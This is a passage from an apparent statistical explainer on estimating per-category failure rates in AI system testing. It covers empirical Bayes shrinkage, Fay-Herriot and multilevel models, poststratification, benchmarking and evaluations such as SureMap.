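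A prior that looks neutral can be a very poor choice here. The uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has a mean of 50% and a strength of 2. It would raise J's estimate from 20% to 29% and give category I, which had no failures, an estimate of 8%.

### Estimating the prior from ten categories

The prior mean and strength in the table were assumptions. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the data instead. The overall rate of 2.8% is a reasonable prior mean, but the strength is much harder to estimate. It depends on the between-category variance:

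τ² = m(1 − m) / (strength + 1)

A high strength therefore means that the true rates are close together. To estimate it, the tester can compare how much the observed rates vary with how much they would vary by chance. A standard measure is the chi-squared statistic for homogeneity:

X² = Σ (yᵢ − nᵢm)² / (nᵢ · m(1 − m))

Here yᵢ and nᵢ are the failures and trials in category i, and m is the overall rate. If all K categories have the same true rate, X² averages about K − 1. If the true rates vary, it averages about

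(K − 1) + (N − Σnᵢ²/N − (K − 1)) / (strength + 1)

where N is the total number of trials. In the running example, X² is 15.5 and the formula becomes 9 + 753/(strength + 1). Setting the two equal gives a strength of about 115, which means a between-category standard deviation of about 1.5 points. This is a moment estimate, because it matches an observed average to its theoretical value. It puts F at 4.0%, H at 3.9% and J at 3.5%.

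The same statistic can test whether the true rates differ at all. Comparing 15.5 with a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.08, but this comparison relies on an approximation for large counts. At a shared rate of 2.8%, eight of the ten categories would have fewer than five expected failures, and four of those would have fewer than one. J's expected count is 0.14, and its single failure contributes 5.4 of the 15.5. With counts this small, the statistic has a standard deviation of about 5.8 when the true rates are equal, compared with 4.2 for the chi-squared distribution. The observed value is only slightly more than one standard deviation above the statistic's average of 9.

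The estimated strength is just as sensitive to a few trial results. The moment estimate would be about 500 if J had passed all five trials and about 29 if J had failed two of them.

The estimated standard deviation also depends on the method. The earlier variance subtraction, which weights every category equally, gave 5.0 points. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, describe another moment method, which gives each category a weight of 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) and solves for the τ² at which the weighted squared deviations add up to their expected value. This method gives 2.9 points for these data. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the prior that makes the observed counts most probable, gives zero.

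The table shows what each answer would mean for the three categories with the highest observed rates, with the prior mean held at 2.8%.

| Method | Between-category standard deviation | Strength | F | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance subtraction, equal weights | 5.0 points | 10 | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Weights of 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) | 2.9 points | 32 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Chi-squared moment estimate | 1.5 points | 115 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
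| Maximum likelihood | 0 | unlimited | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

J, H and F each rank worst under one of the methods, and under the last there is no worst category. The methods disagree because they rely on different categories. The high rates in F, H and J suggest real differences. But the four largest categories, where real differences would be easiest to see, have rates between 2% and 4% and vary less than chance alone would usually produce. Maximum likelihood relies more on these large categories. Even so, the observed counts are about a third as probable with a strength of 115 as with no differences, and about an eighth as probable with a strength of 50. With 28 failures across ten categories, we can rule out very large differences but can hardly distinguish moderate differences from none.

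Adding categories makes the estimate of between-category variance more precise, but only slowly. With 36 cities and more than 5,000 people, Efron and Morris estimated the between-city variance as 0.0122, with a standard error of 0.0041, about a third of the estimate. They considered values from 0.0040 to 0.0372 plausible, a ninefold range.

### Plug-in estimates and full Bayesian models

Plug-in empirical Bayes puts the estimated mean and strength into the formula and treats them as known. The loss of accuracy can be small. Datta and Ghosh give exact results for the normal model with equal sampling variances. With ten categories whose true values vary as much as the noise does, the direct estimates have a total expected squared error of 10 units. Shrinking toward an estimated mean reduces this to 5.5 if the analyst knows τ², and to 6.5 if the analyst has to estimate it.

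The larger problem is that the plug-in method understates the uncertainty in its estimates. Datta and Ghosh show that uncertainty about τ² adds a term to each category's posterior variance, and that this term grows with the square of the distance between the direct estimate and the common value. The plug-in method omits this term, so its error bars are most misleading for the most extreme categories, which a tester is most likely to look at.

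A full Bayesian model treats the prior's mean and strength as unknown and gives them a prior of their own. It is called a hierarchical or multilevel model because it has several levels of distributions. *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, a set of course notes from the University of Illinois, uses tumour rates in 71 groups of laboratory rats as its example. The groups' rates come from a beta distribution with unknown parameters, which have their own prior. The final estimates average over the plausible priors for the groups' rates, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

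To simplify the running example, suppose the tester fixes the prior mean at 3% and considers three strengths, 30, 115 and 500, equally likely before seeing the results. After the results, their probabilities are about 3%, 28% and 70%. A plug-in analysis would use only the most probable strength, 500, and estimate F's failure rate as 3.3%, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging over the three strengths gives 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The larger standard deviation better reflects the tester's uncertainty, because it allows for the possibility that the categories differ more than a strength of 500 implies.

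In practice, the strength of shrinkage can take any value in a continuous range, and software averages over these values by simulation. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, does this with the 1970 baseball data.

With only ten categories, the choice of prior for the strength still affects the answer. In the simplified version, adding a fourth option of 5,000 would have pulled all the estimates closer to 3%. With a full Bayesian model, the tester has to state this assumption and can see how much uncertainty remains, but the model can't add information that the data lack.

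Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, apply the beta-binomial model to test scores and give an example in which the result depends mostly on the prior. Two models complete three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B's true accuracy is 2.5 percentage points higher than model A's on the small task and equal on the others. On the small task, B gets 115 of the 200 questions right and A gets 100. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, so it doesn't detect B's advantage, while the Bayesian interval excludes zero and correctly indicates that B is better.

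But the two models in the example have different priors, each worth about 4,000 questions. A's prior is centred on 50% and B's on 52.5%, so the analysis starts with B ahead by the right amount. If both priors had been centred on 50%, the estimated difference in average accuracy would have been about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3, and an interval of similar width would have included zero. A strong prior can make the score on a small task much more stable, but it can also determine the result, so a report should state the prior's mean and strength.

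### Does the worst category still need a correction?

Picking the highest direct estimate leads to an upward bias, but the highest shrunken estimate needs no correction for that bias if the prior is right.

The statistician Philip Dawid made the general argument in 1994 that a posterior distribution already accounts for all the results, including which category came out worst, so choosing a category based on those results does not change it. As a consequence, García Rasines writes in *Selective Inference*, the posterior mean is unbiased after selection under any selection rule when the true values come from the prior.

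Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates this with a simulation. Each run draws ten true drug effects from a normal prior and adds noise with four times the prior's variance, so the correct weight on an observed effect is 0.2. Senn picked one drug at random in half of the 1,000 runs and the drug with the highest observed effect in the other half. The slope of true effects on observed effects was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest. The same shrinkage was right for both groups, even though the highest observed effects were much too high.

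Shrinkage also lowers the highest estimate, on average, by exactly its selection bias. Hu and Tang's formula gives that bias as κ · e²/√(s² + e²), where s and e are the standard deviations of the true values and the noise. The highest observed value lies on average κ · √(s² + e²) above the mean. Shrinkage removes a fraction e²/(s² + e²) of that distance, which is κ · e²/√(s² + e²).

#### Tweedie's formula

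The correction has a form that doesn't mention the prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines it as a way to correct the largest of many estimates. If an estimate z is normal around its true value μ with variance σ², and f(z) is the density of the estimates across all categories, then

E[μ | z] = z + σ² · (d/dz) log f(z)

The proof starts from the density f(z), which averages the normal density around μ over all the values μ can take. Differentiating that normal density with respect to z multiplies it by (μ − z)/σ². Dividing the derivative of f by f therefore gives the posterior average of (μ − z)/σ², and rearranging yields the formula.

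At the high end of the observed estimates, f is falling, so its logarithm has a negative slope and the formula corrects the estimates downward. If the prior is normal, f is normal with variance τ² + σ², and the formula reduces to the weighted average in the normal model. For other priors, the shrinkage can vary across the range. For example, an isolated group of very high estimates may need little correction.

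An analyst with enough estimates can work out f from their histogram without specifying a prior. Geneticists do this when they test huge numbers of DNA variants for links to a disease, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023) describes. A tester with ten categories has far too few to show the slope of f at its upper end, and because the categories differ in size, there is no single f. The tester therefore has to assume a shape for the prior, such as a beta distribution.

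#### When the prior is wrong

Whether a shrunken estimate is immune to selection depends entirely on the prior. A very wide prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, so the selection bias remains. García Rasines points out that such priors, which analysts often use because they seem uninformative, amount here to a strong assumption that the true value is probably so large that selection hardly matters.

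In the earlier example of 50 categories with 20 trials each, every true rate was 3%, but the highest observed rate averaged 14.0%. Shrinking that rate with a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 50 lowers the average to 6.1%. This is still about 3 points too high because a strength of 50 is too low when all the categories have the same true rate. It leaves room for differences between them that don't exist.

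The shrunken estimate can also be too low. When one of the 50 categories had a true rate of 15%, the category with the highest observed rate had an average true rate of 8.9%. Shrinkage with the same prior gave that category an average estimate of 7.2%, which is still much closer to the true rate than the unshrunken average of 17.8%.

Senn's second example shows that the structure of the prior matters as well as its width. The highest of several observed drug effects is 3, the others average 1, and the noise has half the variance of the prior. If the true effects are independent draws from a known prior, the estimate for the highest is 2, regardless of how many other drugs there are or what their results are. But similar drugs may share an effect that the analyst has to learn from the data. If that shared effect is the only source of variation in the true effects, the estimate falls to about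 1.3 with five drugs and 1.0 with 100. The two priors are identical for a single drug and differ only in how they connect one drug to another. Estimating the prior mean from all ten test categories makes the same kind of connection between them.

A method that does well on average can still have large errors for particular true values. García Rasines describes an analyst who reports 90% intervals only for positive observations. Averaged over the prior, the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. But for a fixed true value, how often they contain it depends much more on that value than it would if the analyst reported intervals for all observations.

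An ordinary posterior doesn't handle every kind of selection. García Rasines, following work by Daniel Yekutieli, separates cases where each selected result comes with a new true value from cases where the true value stays fixed while the data are redrawn. Picking the worst of ten different categories is the first kind and needs no further correction. But if a tester ran the same category several times and reported only a run with a high failure rate, the true rate would be the same in every run, and an estimate based on the reported run would need a correction for how that run was chosen.

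Evidence from clinical trials shows that shrinkage can improve estimates and that the improvement depends on the prior. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (2025) compares ordinary and Bayesian estimates in 18,368 simulated trials. Among the trials with statistically significant results, the ordinary estimates overstated the effect by 0.21 on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time. The Bayesian estimates had an average bias of −0.01, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time without adjustment for the selection of significant results.

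*Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* reports less favourable results for trials that compare several treatments and continue with the best. Empirical Bayes shrinkage worked very well when the treatments were equally effective. When their effects differed widely, its estimates were more biased than the uncorrected ones, and the bias grew with the number of treatments. The paper suggests that this tendency to overcorrect may be acceptable when overestimating a treatment's effect is worse than underestimating it, but in safety testing, underestimating a failure rate is usually the worse mistake.

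## How do survey models use what categories have in common?

The methods in the last section shrink every category's estimate toward one common rate, which makes sense only if the tester has no prior reason to expect higher failure rates in some categories than in others. Testers often do have such a reason. The previous version of the system may have failed more in some categories, or some categories may contain harder prompts. Survey statisticians use this kind of knowledge to predict each category's rate, then shrink the direct estimate toward that prediction.

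### Shrinking toward a prediction

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published the standard model in 1979. Fay and Herriot needed figures for income per person in places with fewer than 1,000 residents, as Datta and Ghosh describe. The income data came from a 20% sample in the 1970 census, so a village of 200 people had data for only about 40 residents.

The Fay-Herriot model has two levels. For category i, with direct estimate yᵢ and true rate θᵢ,

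yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + vᵢ

The sampling error eᵢ has variance σᵢ². The predictor xᵢ is something the analyst knows about the category as a whole, and there can be several. The last term, vᵢ, is the part of the true rate that the predictors miss, and its variance is τ². The estimate is then a weighted average, as before:

estimate = w · yᵢ + (1 − w) · (b₀ + b₁xᵢ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

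The formula is the same as the earlier one, except that the regression prediction replaces the overall mean, and τ² now measures the differences between categories that the predictors don't explain. Good predictors make τ² smaller, so the direct estimate gets less weight.

Fay and Herriot estimated τ² with the moment method that gave a between-category standard deviation of 2.9 points for the running example. The analyst now measures deviations from the regression predictions, and so refits the regression for each trial value of τ². With m categories and p regression coefficients, the weighted squared deviations should add up to m − p.

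Rao and Molina give the figures for the income data in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*. Fay and Herriot worked with the logarithm of income and approximated the sampling variance for a place with N residents as 9/N. For a place with 200 residents, the variance is 0.045, which corresponds to a standard error of about 21%. With county income as the only predictor, τ² for Kansas was 0.064, so the direct estimate for such a place would get 59% of the weight. Adding housing values and tax returns as predictors reduced τ² to 0.020 and the weight to 31%. If we ignore the error in the fitted coefficients and in τ², the typical error falls from 21% to 16% with county income alone, and to 12% with all the predictors.

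The table compares the estimates with complete censuses of 24 places in 1973. It gives each estimate's average error as a percentage of the census figure. The shrunken estimates come from a compromise version of the method that limits the shrinkage.

| Population of place | Places | Direct estimate | Shrunken estimate | County figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
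| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1% | 15.6% | 19.3% |

The shrunken estimate was closer than the direct one in 15 of the 24 places. In one place, the county figure was wrong by 99.7%, and shrinking toward the prediction increased the error from 60.7% to 78.7%. The shrunken estimates were also consistently too high, partly because the 1973 censuses, unlike the 1970 census, did not fill in missing incomes.

In the running example, suppose the tester had run the previous version of the system on thousands of prompts, and a regression on those results predicts failure rates of 2% for category F and 6% for J. If τ is 1.5 percentage points, the direct estimates get weights of 25% and 4%, as before. F's estimate becomes 3.4% and J's becomes 6.6%, compared with 4.0% and 3.5% when both moved toward 2.8%. J now looks worse than F, but almost entirely because of how the old version behaved. If the developer has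 since fixed the problem in J, five new trials will barely change the estimate.

#### The sampling variance is also an estimate

The model treats each σᵢ² as known, but in practice it is also an estimate, as *Small Area Predictors with Dual Shrinkage of Means and Variances* (2015) points out. When every category is small, adding more categories doesn't make the individual variance estimates accurate.

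This can prevent shrinkage where a tester needs it most. The estimated sampling variance is zero for G and I, so their weight w is 1 and the model leaves both at 0%. Statisticians usually smooth the variances first. For example, in a study of people missed by Canada's 1991 census, the analyst predicted the variance for each of 96 groups from its size. A tester can do something similar by calculating every category's variance from the pooled rate of 2.8%, as before.

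The regression prediction is also less reliable for a category unlike the others. Datta and Ghosh estimated median family income in 15 southeastern US states, using an updated census figure as the predictor. With every state's sampling variance set to the average, the model's estimated mean squared error in Delaware, where the census figure was close to the 15-state average, was 62% lower than the direct estimate's. In Maryland, which had the highest census figure, it was only 21% lower.

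### Using data on each trial

The Fay-Herriot model is an area-level model because it needs only one direct estimate and one set of predictors per category. A unit-level model uses data on each trial. In 1988, George Battese, Rachel Harter and Wayne Fuller published the standard example, an estimate of the area planted with corn in 12 Iowa counties.

Farm interviews gave the hectares of corn in 36 segments of land, between one and five per county. Satellite images covered all the land, and a computer had classified each pixel of about 0.45 hectares by crop. For segment j in county i, the model is

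yᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁xᵢⱼ + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the hectares of corn, xᵢⱼ is the number of corn pixels, vᵢ is a county effect with variance τ², and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error, with variance s². The published model had a second predictor, the number of soybean pixels.

The sampled segments might happen to contain more corn than the rest of their county. The satellite data reveal this, because they give both the average pixel count in the sample, x̄ᵢ, and the average in the whole county, X̄ᵢ. When the sample is a small part of the county, the estimate is approximately

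w · [ȳᵢ + b₁(X̄ᵢ − x̄ᵢ)] + (1 − w) · (b₀ + b₁X̄ᵢ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²/nᵢ)

The part in square brackets is the county's own average, corrected for an unrepresentative sample. In the three counties with one segment each, the combined estimate had a standard error 25 to 30% lower than the corrected average alone. In counties with five segments, it was only 6 or 7% lower.

A tester could use a unit-level model with predictors such as the length of a prompt or whether it contains a known attack. This avoids a separate variance estimate for every category, because s² is estimated from all the trials together. But the tester needs the predictors for every trial, and their averages for the whole population of prompts in each category. Rao and Molina say that area-level models apply more widely because area-level predictors are easier to find.

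### A category with no trials

The direct estimate for an untested category is undefined. In the weighted averages, w is zero, so the estimate is simply the prediction:

- With one common mean, every untested category gets the same rate, 2.8% in the running example.
- In the Fay-Herriot model, it gets b₀ + b₁xᵢ, based on what the tester knows about the category as a whole.
- In the unit-level model, it gets b₀ + b₁X̄ᵢ. An Iowa county without any interviews would still have an estimate, based on its own satellite images.

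The mean squared error of such a prediction is τ² plus the error from estimating the coefficients. More trials in other categories can reduce the second part but not τ², because they provide no information about how far this category departs from the regression. With a τ of 1.5 percentage points, a prediction for an untested category has a typical error of at least 1.5 points. The typical error for J, which had five trials, was also about 1.5 points, so five trials barely improve the prediction under this model.

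The small difference is reason to distrust both estimates. τ² comes from the tested categories, and an untested category may differ from them in ways the regression can't capture. Rao and Molina add that model-based estimates can be better than direct ones and still not be accurate enough for their intended use.

### Topics, languages and user groups

A tester may want failure rates for each topic, language and user group, and for each combination of the three. With ten topics, five languages and four user groups, there are 200 combinations. If 1,000 trials are spread evenly, each combination gets five, but each topic gets 100, each language 200 and each user group 250.

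A multilevel logistic regression uses this overlap. It works with the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), because a sum of effects on the logarithm of the odds always converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%. For topic t, language l and user group u,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Tₜ + Lₗ + Uᵤ + Iₜₗᵤ

The topic effects T come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data. The language effects L, the user-group effects U and the interactions I each have their own distribution. If languages hardly differ, the estimated variance of L is small and the model shrinks all the language effects toward zero, even if it leaves large differences between topics.

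Suppose the baseline failure rate is 2.8%, one topic doubles the odds of failure and one language triples them. The combination then has six times the baseline odds, or a failure rate of 14.7%. The model can give this estimate even if nobody has tested that topic in that language.

The interaction I allows for a combination that is worse, or better, than its parts suggest. A combination with no trials has an estimated interaction of zero, though the true value may differ. If the interactions have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the failure rate averaged over their possible values is nearly 19%. Converting only the central estimate to a rate gives an answer that is too low on average, because a positive interaction raises the rate by more than an equally large negative one lowers it. The analyst should therefore convert each possible value to a rate before averaging.

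This model predicts a combination's failure rate only from its parts, so it can miss a combination that is unusually dangerous. If a system handles both weapons questions and Swahili well but fails on weapons questions in Swahili, the tester needs trials of that combination to find out.

### When the test mix differs from the mix in use

Testers choose how many cases to put in each category, and users rarely ask about the categories in the same proportions. Poststratification corrects for this by weighting each category's estimate by its share of actual use:

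overall rate = Σ Nᵢ · (estimate for category i) / Σ Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of uses in category i. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little combined this step with a multilevel logistic regression in 1997. The combination, multilevel regression with poststratification, is now a standard way to forecast election results in individual constituencies from one national poll.

A survey model can correct a very unbalanced sample. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues estimated support for the candidates in the 2012 US presidential election from a survey of Xbox players. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The corrected estimates agreed with those from large, representative polls.

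In the running example, category A has 40% of the trials and H has 2%. Suppose these shares are reversed in actual use. The direct estimates then give an overall failure rate of 5.8%, instead of 2.8%. Much of that figure comes from H, which had two failures in 20 trials and now has 40% of the weight. The shrunken estimates, with a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 50, give 3.8%. Reweighting gives the sparse categories more influence, so the choice of shrinkage method has a larger effect on the overall rate.

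The same formula works within a category. If a topic has a failure rate of 2% in English and 8% in Swahili, a test with equal numbers of prompts in each language gives 5%. If 95% of users write in English and the rest in Swahili, the rate in use is 2.3%. A tester comparing two topics should therefore check whether they have the same mix of languages. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses similar weighting in simulations to estimate how a model would perform on a subgroup with a different distribution of characteristics or outcomes.

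Poststratification corrects only for differences that the categories capture. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested selection that depends on the outcome itself. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated language models' responses. As the sample grew, the resulting bias persisted and the intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A company that grades mainly the conversations its users complain about would have the same problem, and no reweighting by topic would remove it.

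### Making the estimates agree with the total

Shrunken estimates usually don't add up to the overall result. In the running example, multiplying each category's shrunken rate by its number of trials and adding the results gives 26.7 expected failures, but the test had 28. A reader who notices the difference may wonder which total is right.

Benchmarking adjusts the category estimates to match a total the analyst trusts. The simplest method multiplies all of them by the same factor. Here the factor is 28/26.7, or about 1.05, which raises F and H from 5.0% to 5.2% and A from 2.1% to 2.2%.

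Another solution is constrained Bayes estimation, which finds the set of estimates with the smallest expected error among those that match the total. If the squared error in each category counts equally, the method puts most of the adjustment on the largest category, because changing its rate has the greatest effect on the total. A rises to 2.3%, while J stays at 4.5%.

Government statisticians benchmark for practical reasons. The US Census Bureau's estimates of poor school-age children helped allocate more than $7 billion to counties for 1997–98, and the Bureau adjusted its county estimates to agree with its state estimates. Rao and Molina report that the county estimates had an average error of 16.4% when checked against the 1990 census. Two simpler methods that carried forward patterns from the 1980 census had errors of about 26%. Those methods also matched the same kind of state totals,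 so the lower error came from the model, not from benchmarking.

Sometimes the estimates have to match several sets of totals at once. The Canadian study had reliable figures for each province and for each group by age and sex. It used raking, which scales the estimates to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until they match both. Rao and Molina note that raking tends to move the estimates back toward the direct estimates.

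Benchmarking mainly gives a tester consistency. The gap between 2.7% and 2.8% is much smaller than the overall rate's standard error of 0.5 points, so closing it does little for accuracy. A large gap would suggest that the model fits the biggest categories badly.

### Tests on machine-learning systems

Since 2021, several research teams have tested models of this kind on machine-learning systems. They usually treat a large dataset as the truth, draw a much smaller sample from it, and measure how accurately each method estimates performance in every group.

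#### Modelling a classifier's scores

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied classifiers that give each patient a risk score. They fitted a multilevel model to the scores, with the patient's group, other characteristics and actual outcome as predictors. They then simulated many scores from the fitted model and used that one set to calculate every performance measure they wanted, including the false positive rate and the AUC, which is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it.

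They ran two tests. One used simulated patients with the demographics of a US health survey, and a population of five million served as the truth. The other drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. Both tests compared their models with the direct estimate for each group. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of their models was more accurate than the direct estimates, and the gains were largest in the smallest groups.

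The choice of model mattered, however. When the scores depended on combinations of attributes, a model without interactions estimated the AUC much less accurately than the direct method, even in some of the larger groups. When the scores had a simpler pattern, a model with many interactions did worse than one without. Miller and colleagues recommend checking each model on held-out data and using direct estimates instead if it fits worse than a simple curve drawn separately for each group. This check correctly flagged the model without interactions.

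Their 95% intervals were narrower than the direct ones but showed "slight overconfidence", meaning they contained the truth somewhat less than 95% of the time, and later tests showed a larger problem.

#### Thirty-two groups of patients

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues used the same diabetes data in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions and split them by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Eight had fewer than ten, including the group of Hispanic women over 80, which had six.

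Their method models the performance measure directly. Let Zₐ be the direct estimate for group a, σₐ² its sampling variance and φₐ a list of the group's features. The method chooses the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimise

Σ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ · Σ |θⱼ|

The first part rewards predictions close to the direct estimates, especially the precise ones. The second part, a lasso penalty, pulls the coefficients toward zero and sets many to exactly zero. The features include an indicator for each race, age band and gender, and another for each of the 32 groups. The group indicators let the regression reproduce every direct estimate when λ is zero, while a very large λ gives all groups the same rate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, selects a value in between.

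Herlihy and colleagues compared this with direct estimates, James-Stein, empirical Bayes and the method of Miller and colleagues. They did so for six performance measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate, over 20 samples:

| Method | Average error | Coverage of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Large, especially in groups of 25 or fewer | Close to nominal |
| Model-based metrics | Larger than for the three methods below | Well below nominal |
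| James-Stein | Much smaller than for direct estimates | Not tested |
| Empirical Bayes | Similar to James-Stein, and slightly the best in large groups | Not tested |
| Structured regression | Similar to James-Stein, and usually the best in small groups | Close to nominal |

Simple empirical Bayes was therefore nearly as accurate as the regression, even though it didn't use race, age or gender and shrank all 32 groups toward one mean. The regression's main practical advantage was that its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones without losing coverage. Because the lasso estimates are biased, ordinary bootstrap intervals would have been too narrow, so Herlihy and colleagues used a bootstrap designed for this kind of regression.

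The poor coverage of model-based metrics comes partly from how the comparison was set up. Herlihy and colleagues gave that method no indicators for the 32 groups, so it couldn't represent a group that departed from the pattern for its race, age and gender. Its intervals were narrow because they left out this important source of error. The result is still a warning to testers, because a model that leaves out real differences between groups can look very precise.

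Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the groups differed at all. They found clear differences in accuracy and the false positive rate, but none in the AUC or the false negative rate. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the false negative rate was the same in all groups. In a second dataset, of speech recordings, the evidence for an interaction between race and gender disappeared when they accounted for repeated recordings of the same speakers.

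#### A prior for overlapping attributes

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, put the same structure into a prior. With two attributes, sex and age, the true error rate of a group is

μ = θ + τ₀Z₀ + τₛZₛ + τₐZₐ + τₛₐZₛₐ

Each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. All groups share Z₀, groups of the same sex share Zₛ, groups of the same age share Zₐ, and every group has its own Zₛₐ. Two groups of women of different ages therefore have a covariance of τ₀² + τₛ². If τₛ is large, a high error rate among young women raises the estimate for older women. With three attributes, there are eight values of τ to set. Some choices of these values reproduce the direct estimates, and others reproduce the pooled estimate.

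SureMap sets these values with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of a method without knowing the true values. Suppose y is normal around the true value μ with variance σ², and a method turns y into an estimate g(y). Then

E[(g(y) − μ)²] = E[(g(y) − y)² − σ² + 2σ² · g′(y)]

The derivation starts by writing g(y) − μ as (g(y) − y) + (y − μ) and squaring it. The cross term contains the unknown μ, but Stein showed that for a normal y, E[(y − μ) · h(y)] = σ² · E[h′(y)] for any smooth function h that doesn't grow too fast. Setting h(y) = g(y) − y removes μ from the right side.

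One term of the formula grows as a method's estimates move away from the data, and another grows as they follow the data more closely. If the method multiplies k estimates by the same weight w, the total estimated error is (1 − w)² · Σyᵢ² − kσ² + 2kσ²w. It is smallest when 1 − w = kσ²/Σyᵢ², which is the James-Stein rule with k in place of k − 2. SureMap minimises the same kind of formula over all its values of τ at once. It needs no held-out data, which is useful when some groups have only a few cases.

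SureMap weights the squared error in each group by the group's size when it chooses the τ values, which is a drawback for anyone interested in small groups. In the running example, an error in category A would count 80 times as much as an equally large error in J.

SureMap still did well on small groups in tests that counted all groups equally. Khodak and colleagues compared it with direct and pooled estimates, a James-Stein rule and structured regression. They used the diabetes records, income predictions by the language model Llama 3 70B, and speech transcriptions by the Whisper model. SureMap was clearly the most accurate on the diabetes and income data, with the largest gains where data were scarce. On the speech data, it was about as accurate as the James-Stein rule. Most of the benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single attributes. Adding interactions between pairs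 of attributes made the estimates slightly worse in one test.

The SureMap paper warns that its method tends to understate differences between groups, so the point estimates alone could make a system look fairer than it is. It recommends adding intervals with methods developed for regression, but it does not measure the coverage of any intervals.

#### Using other clients' results

Several companies often buy the same model and test it on their own users. SureMap can use their results to estimate θ, the starting rate for each group, so θ can differ between groups. Each company only has to share its group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, so it can keep the individual records private.

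Khodak and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income. They trained it on census data from California and evaluated it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, treating each as a separate client. With a tenth of the data, sharing results roughly halved the error of the direct estimates for a typical client and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50. In a test with 20 sets of speech recordings, sharing reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding results from one other client was enough to beat every method that used only a single client's data.

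For a tester with five trials in category J, another organisation's tests of J could be more useful than tests of the other nine categories. The closest equivalent in the Fay-Herriot model is a predictor based on earlier results, which is also less reliable if the other organisation's users or prompts are very different from the tester's.

#### When a common mean is not enough

Kawano and colleagues applied the Fay-Herriot model to tests of language models. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from a 10% sample of 9,324 questions, or about 27 questions per type. They also knew how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, a measure of its difficulty.

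They used this measure twice. First, they corrected each direct estimate for a sample that happened to be easier or harder than the full set, much as the Iowa estimates correct for unrepresentative segments. Then they shrank the corrected estimate toward a regression on each task type's average difficulty. The table gives the typical error in percentage points over 100 samples.

| Method | Typical error |
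|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 |
| Direct estimate, corrected for difficulty | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot, shrinking the uncorrected estimate | 6.7 |
| Fay-Herriot, shrinking the corrected estimate | 6.1 |
| The same, with shared effects for related task types | 5.9 |

The intervals for all these methods contained the true accuracy between 93% and 95% of the time. But shrinking the direct estimates toward one common mean barely improved them, whereas in the diabetes tests simple empirical Bayes did almost as well as a regression. This is probably because phi-4's accuracy varied widely between types of task, so a common mean was a poor guide to any one of them, while many of the patient groups had similar rates.

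A predictor that works well for individual questions may not work well for categories. Two older models' answers had almost the same correlation with phi-4's, 0.31 and 0.33. When averaged by task type, however, the answers of one, a small general model, reduced the error much more than those of the other, a mathematics specialist. The specialist did well on mathematics tasks and badly on instruction-following, so its averages were a misleading guide to phi-4's strengths.

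A tester therefore has to find out which model suits their own data without true rates to compare the estimates with. They can hold out some trials and see how well each model predicts them, but the held-out rates are noisy too. Splitting category H's 20 trials into five equal parts, for example, leaves only four trials in each. At a true rate of 2.8%, the failure rate in four trials has a standard error of 8.2 percentage points, so even a perfect estimate would appear to be wrong by about that much.

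Kawano and colleagues derive a score that subtracts this noise and accounts for the fitted and held-out trials coming from the same sample. They tested it on 68,371 rated responses from PRISM, in 63 categories, again sampling 10%. The score chose between seven methods about as well as ordinary cross-validation or a separate validation sample of equal size. Only the score gave an error estimate close to the chosen method's true error, while the others overstated it several times over. In their detailed example, the score picked a Fay-Herriot model that used a language model's ratings and features of the conversations. In the quarter of categories with the least precise direct estimates, the model reduced the average interval width from 15 points to 7 on a scale of 1 to 100.

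## What changes when the categories are made of language-model prompts?

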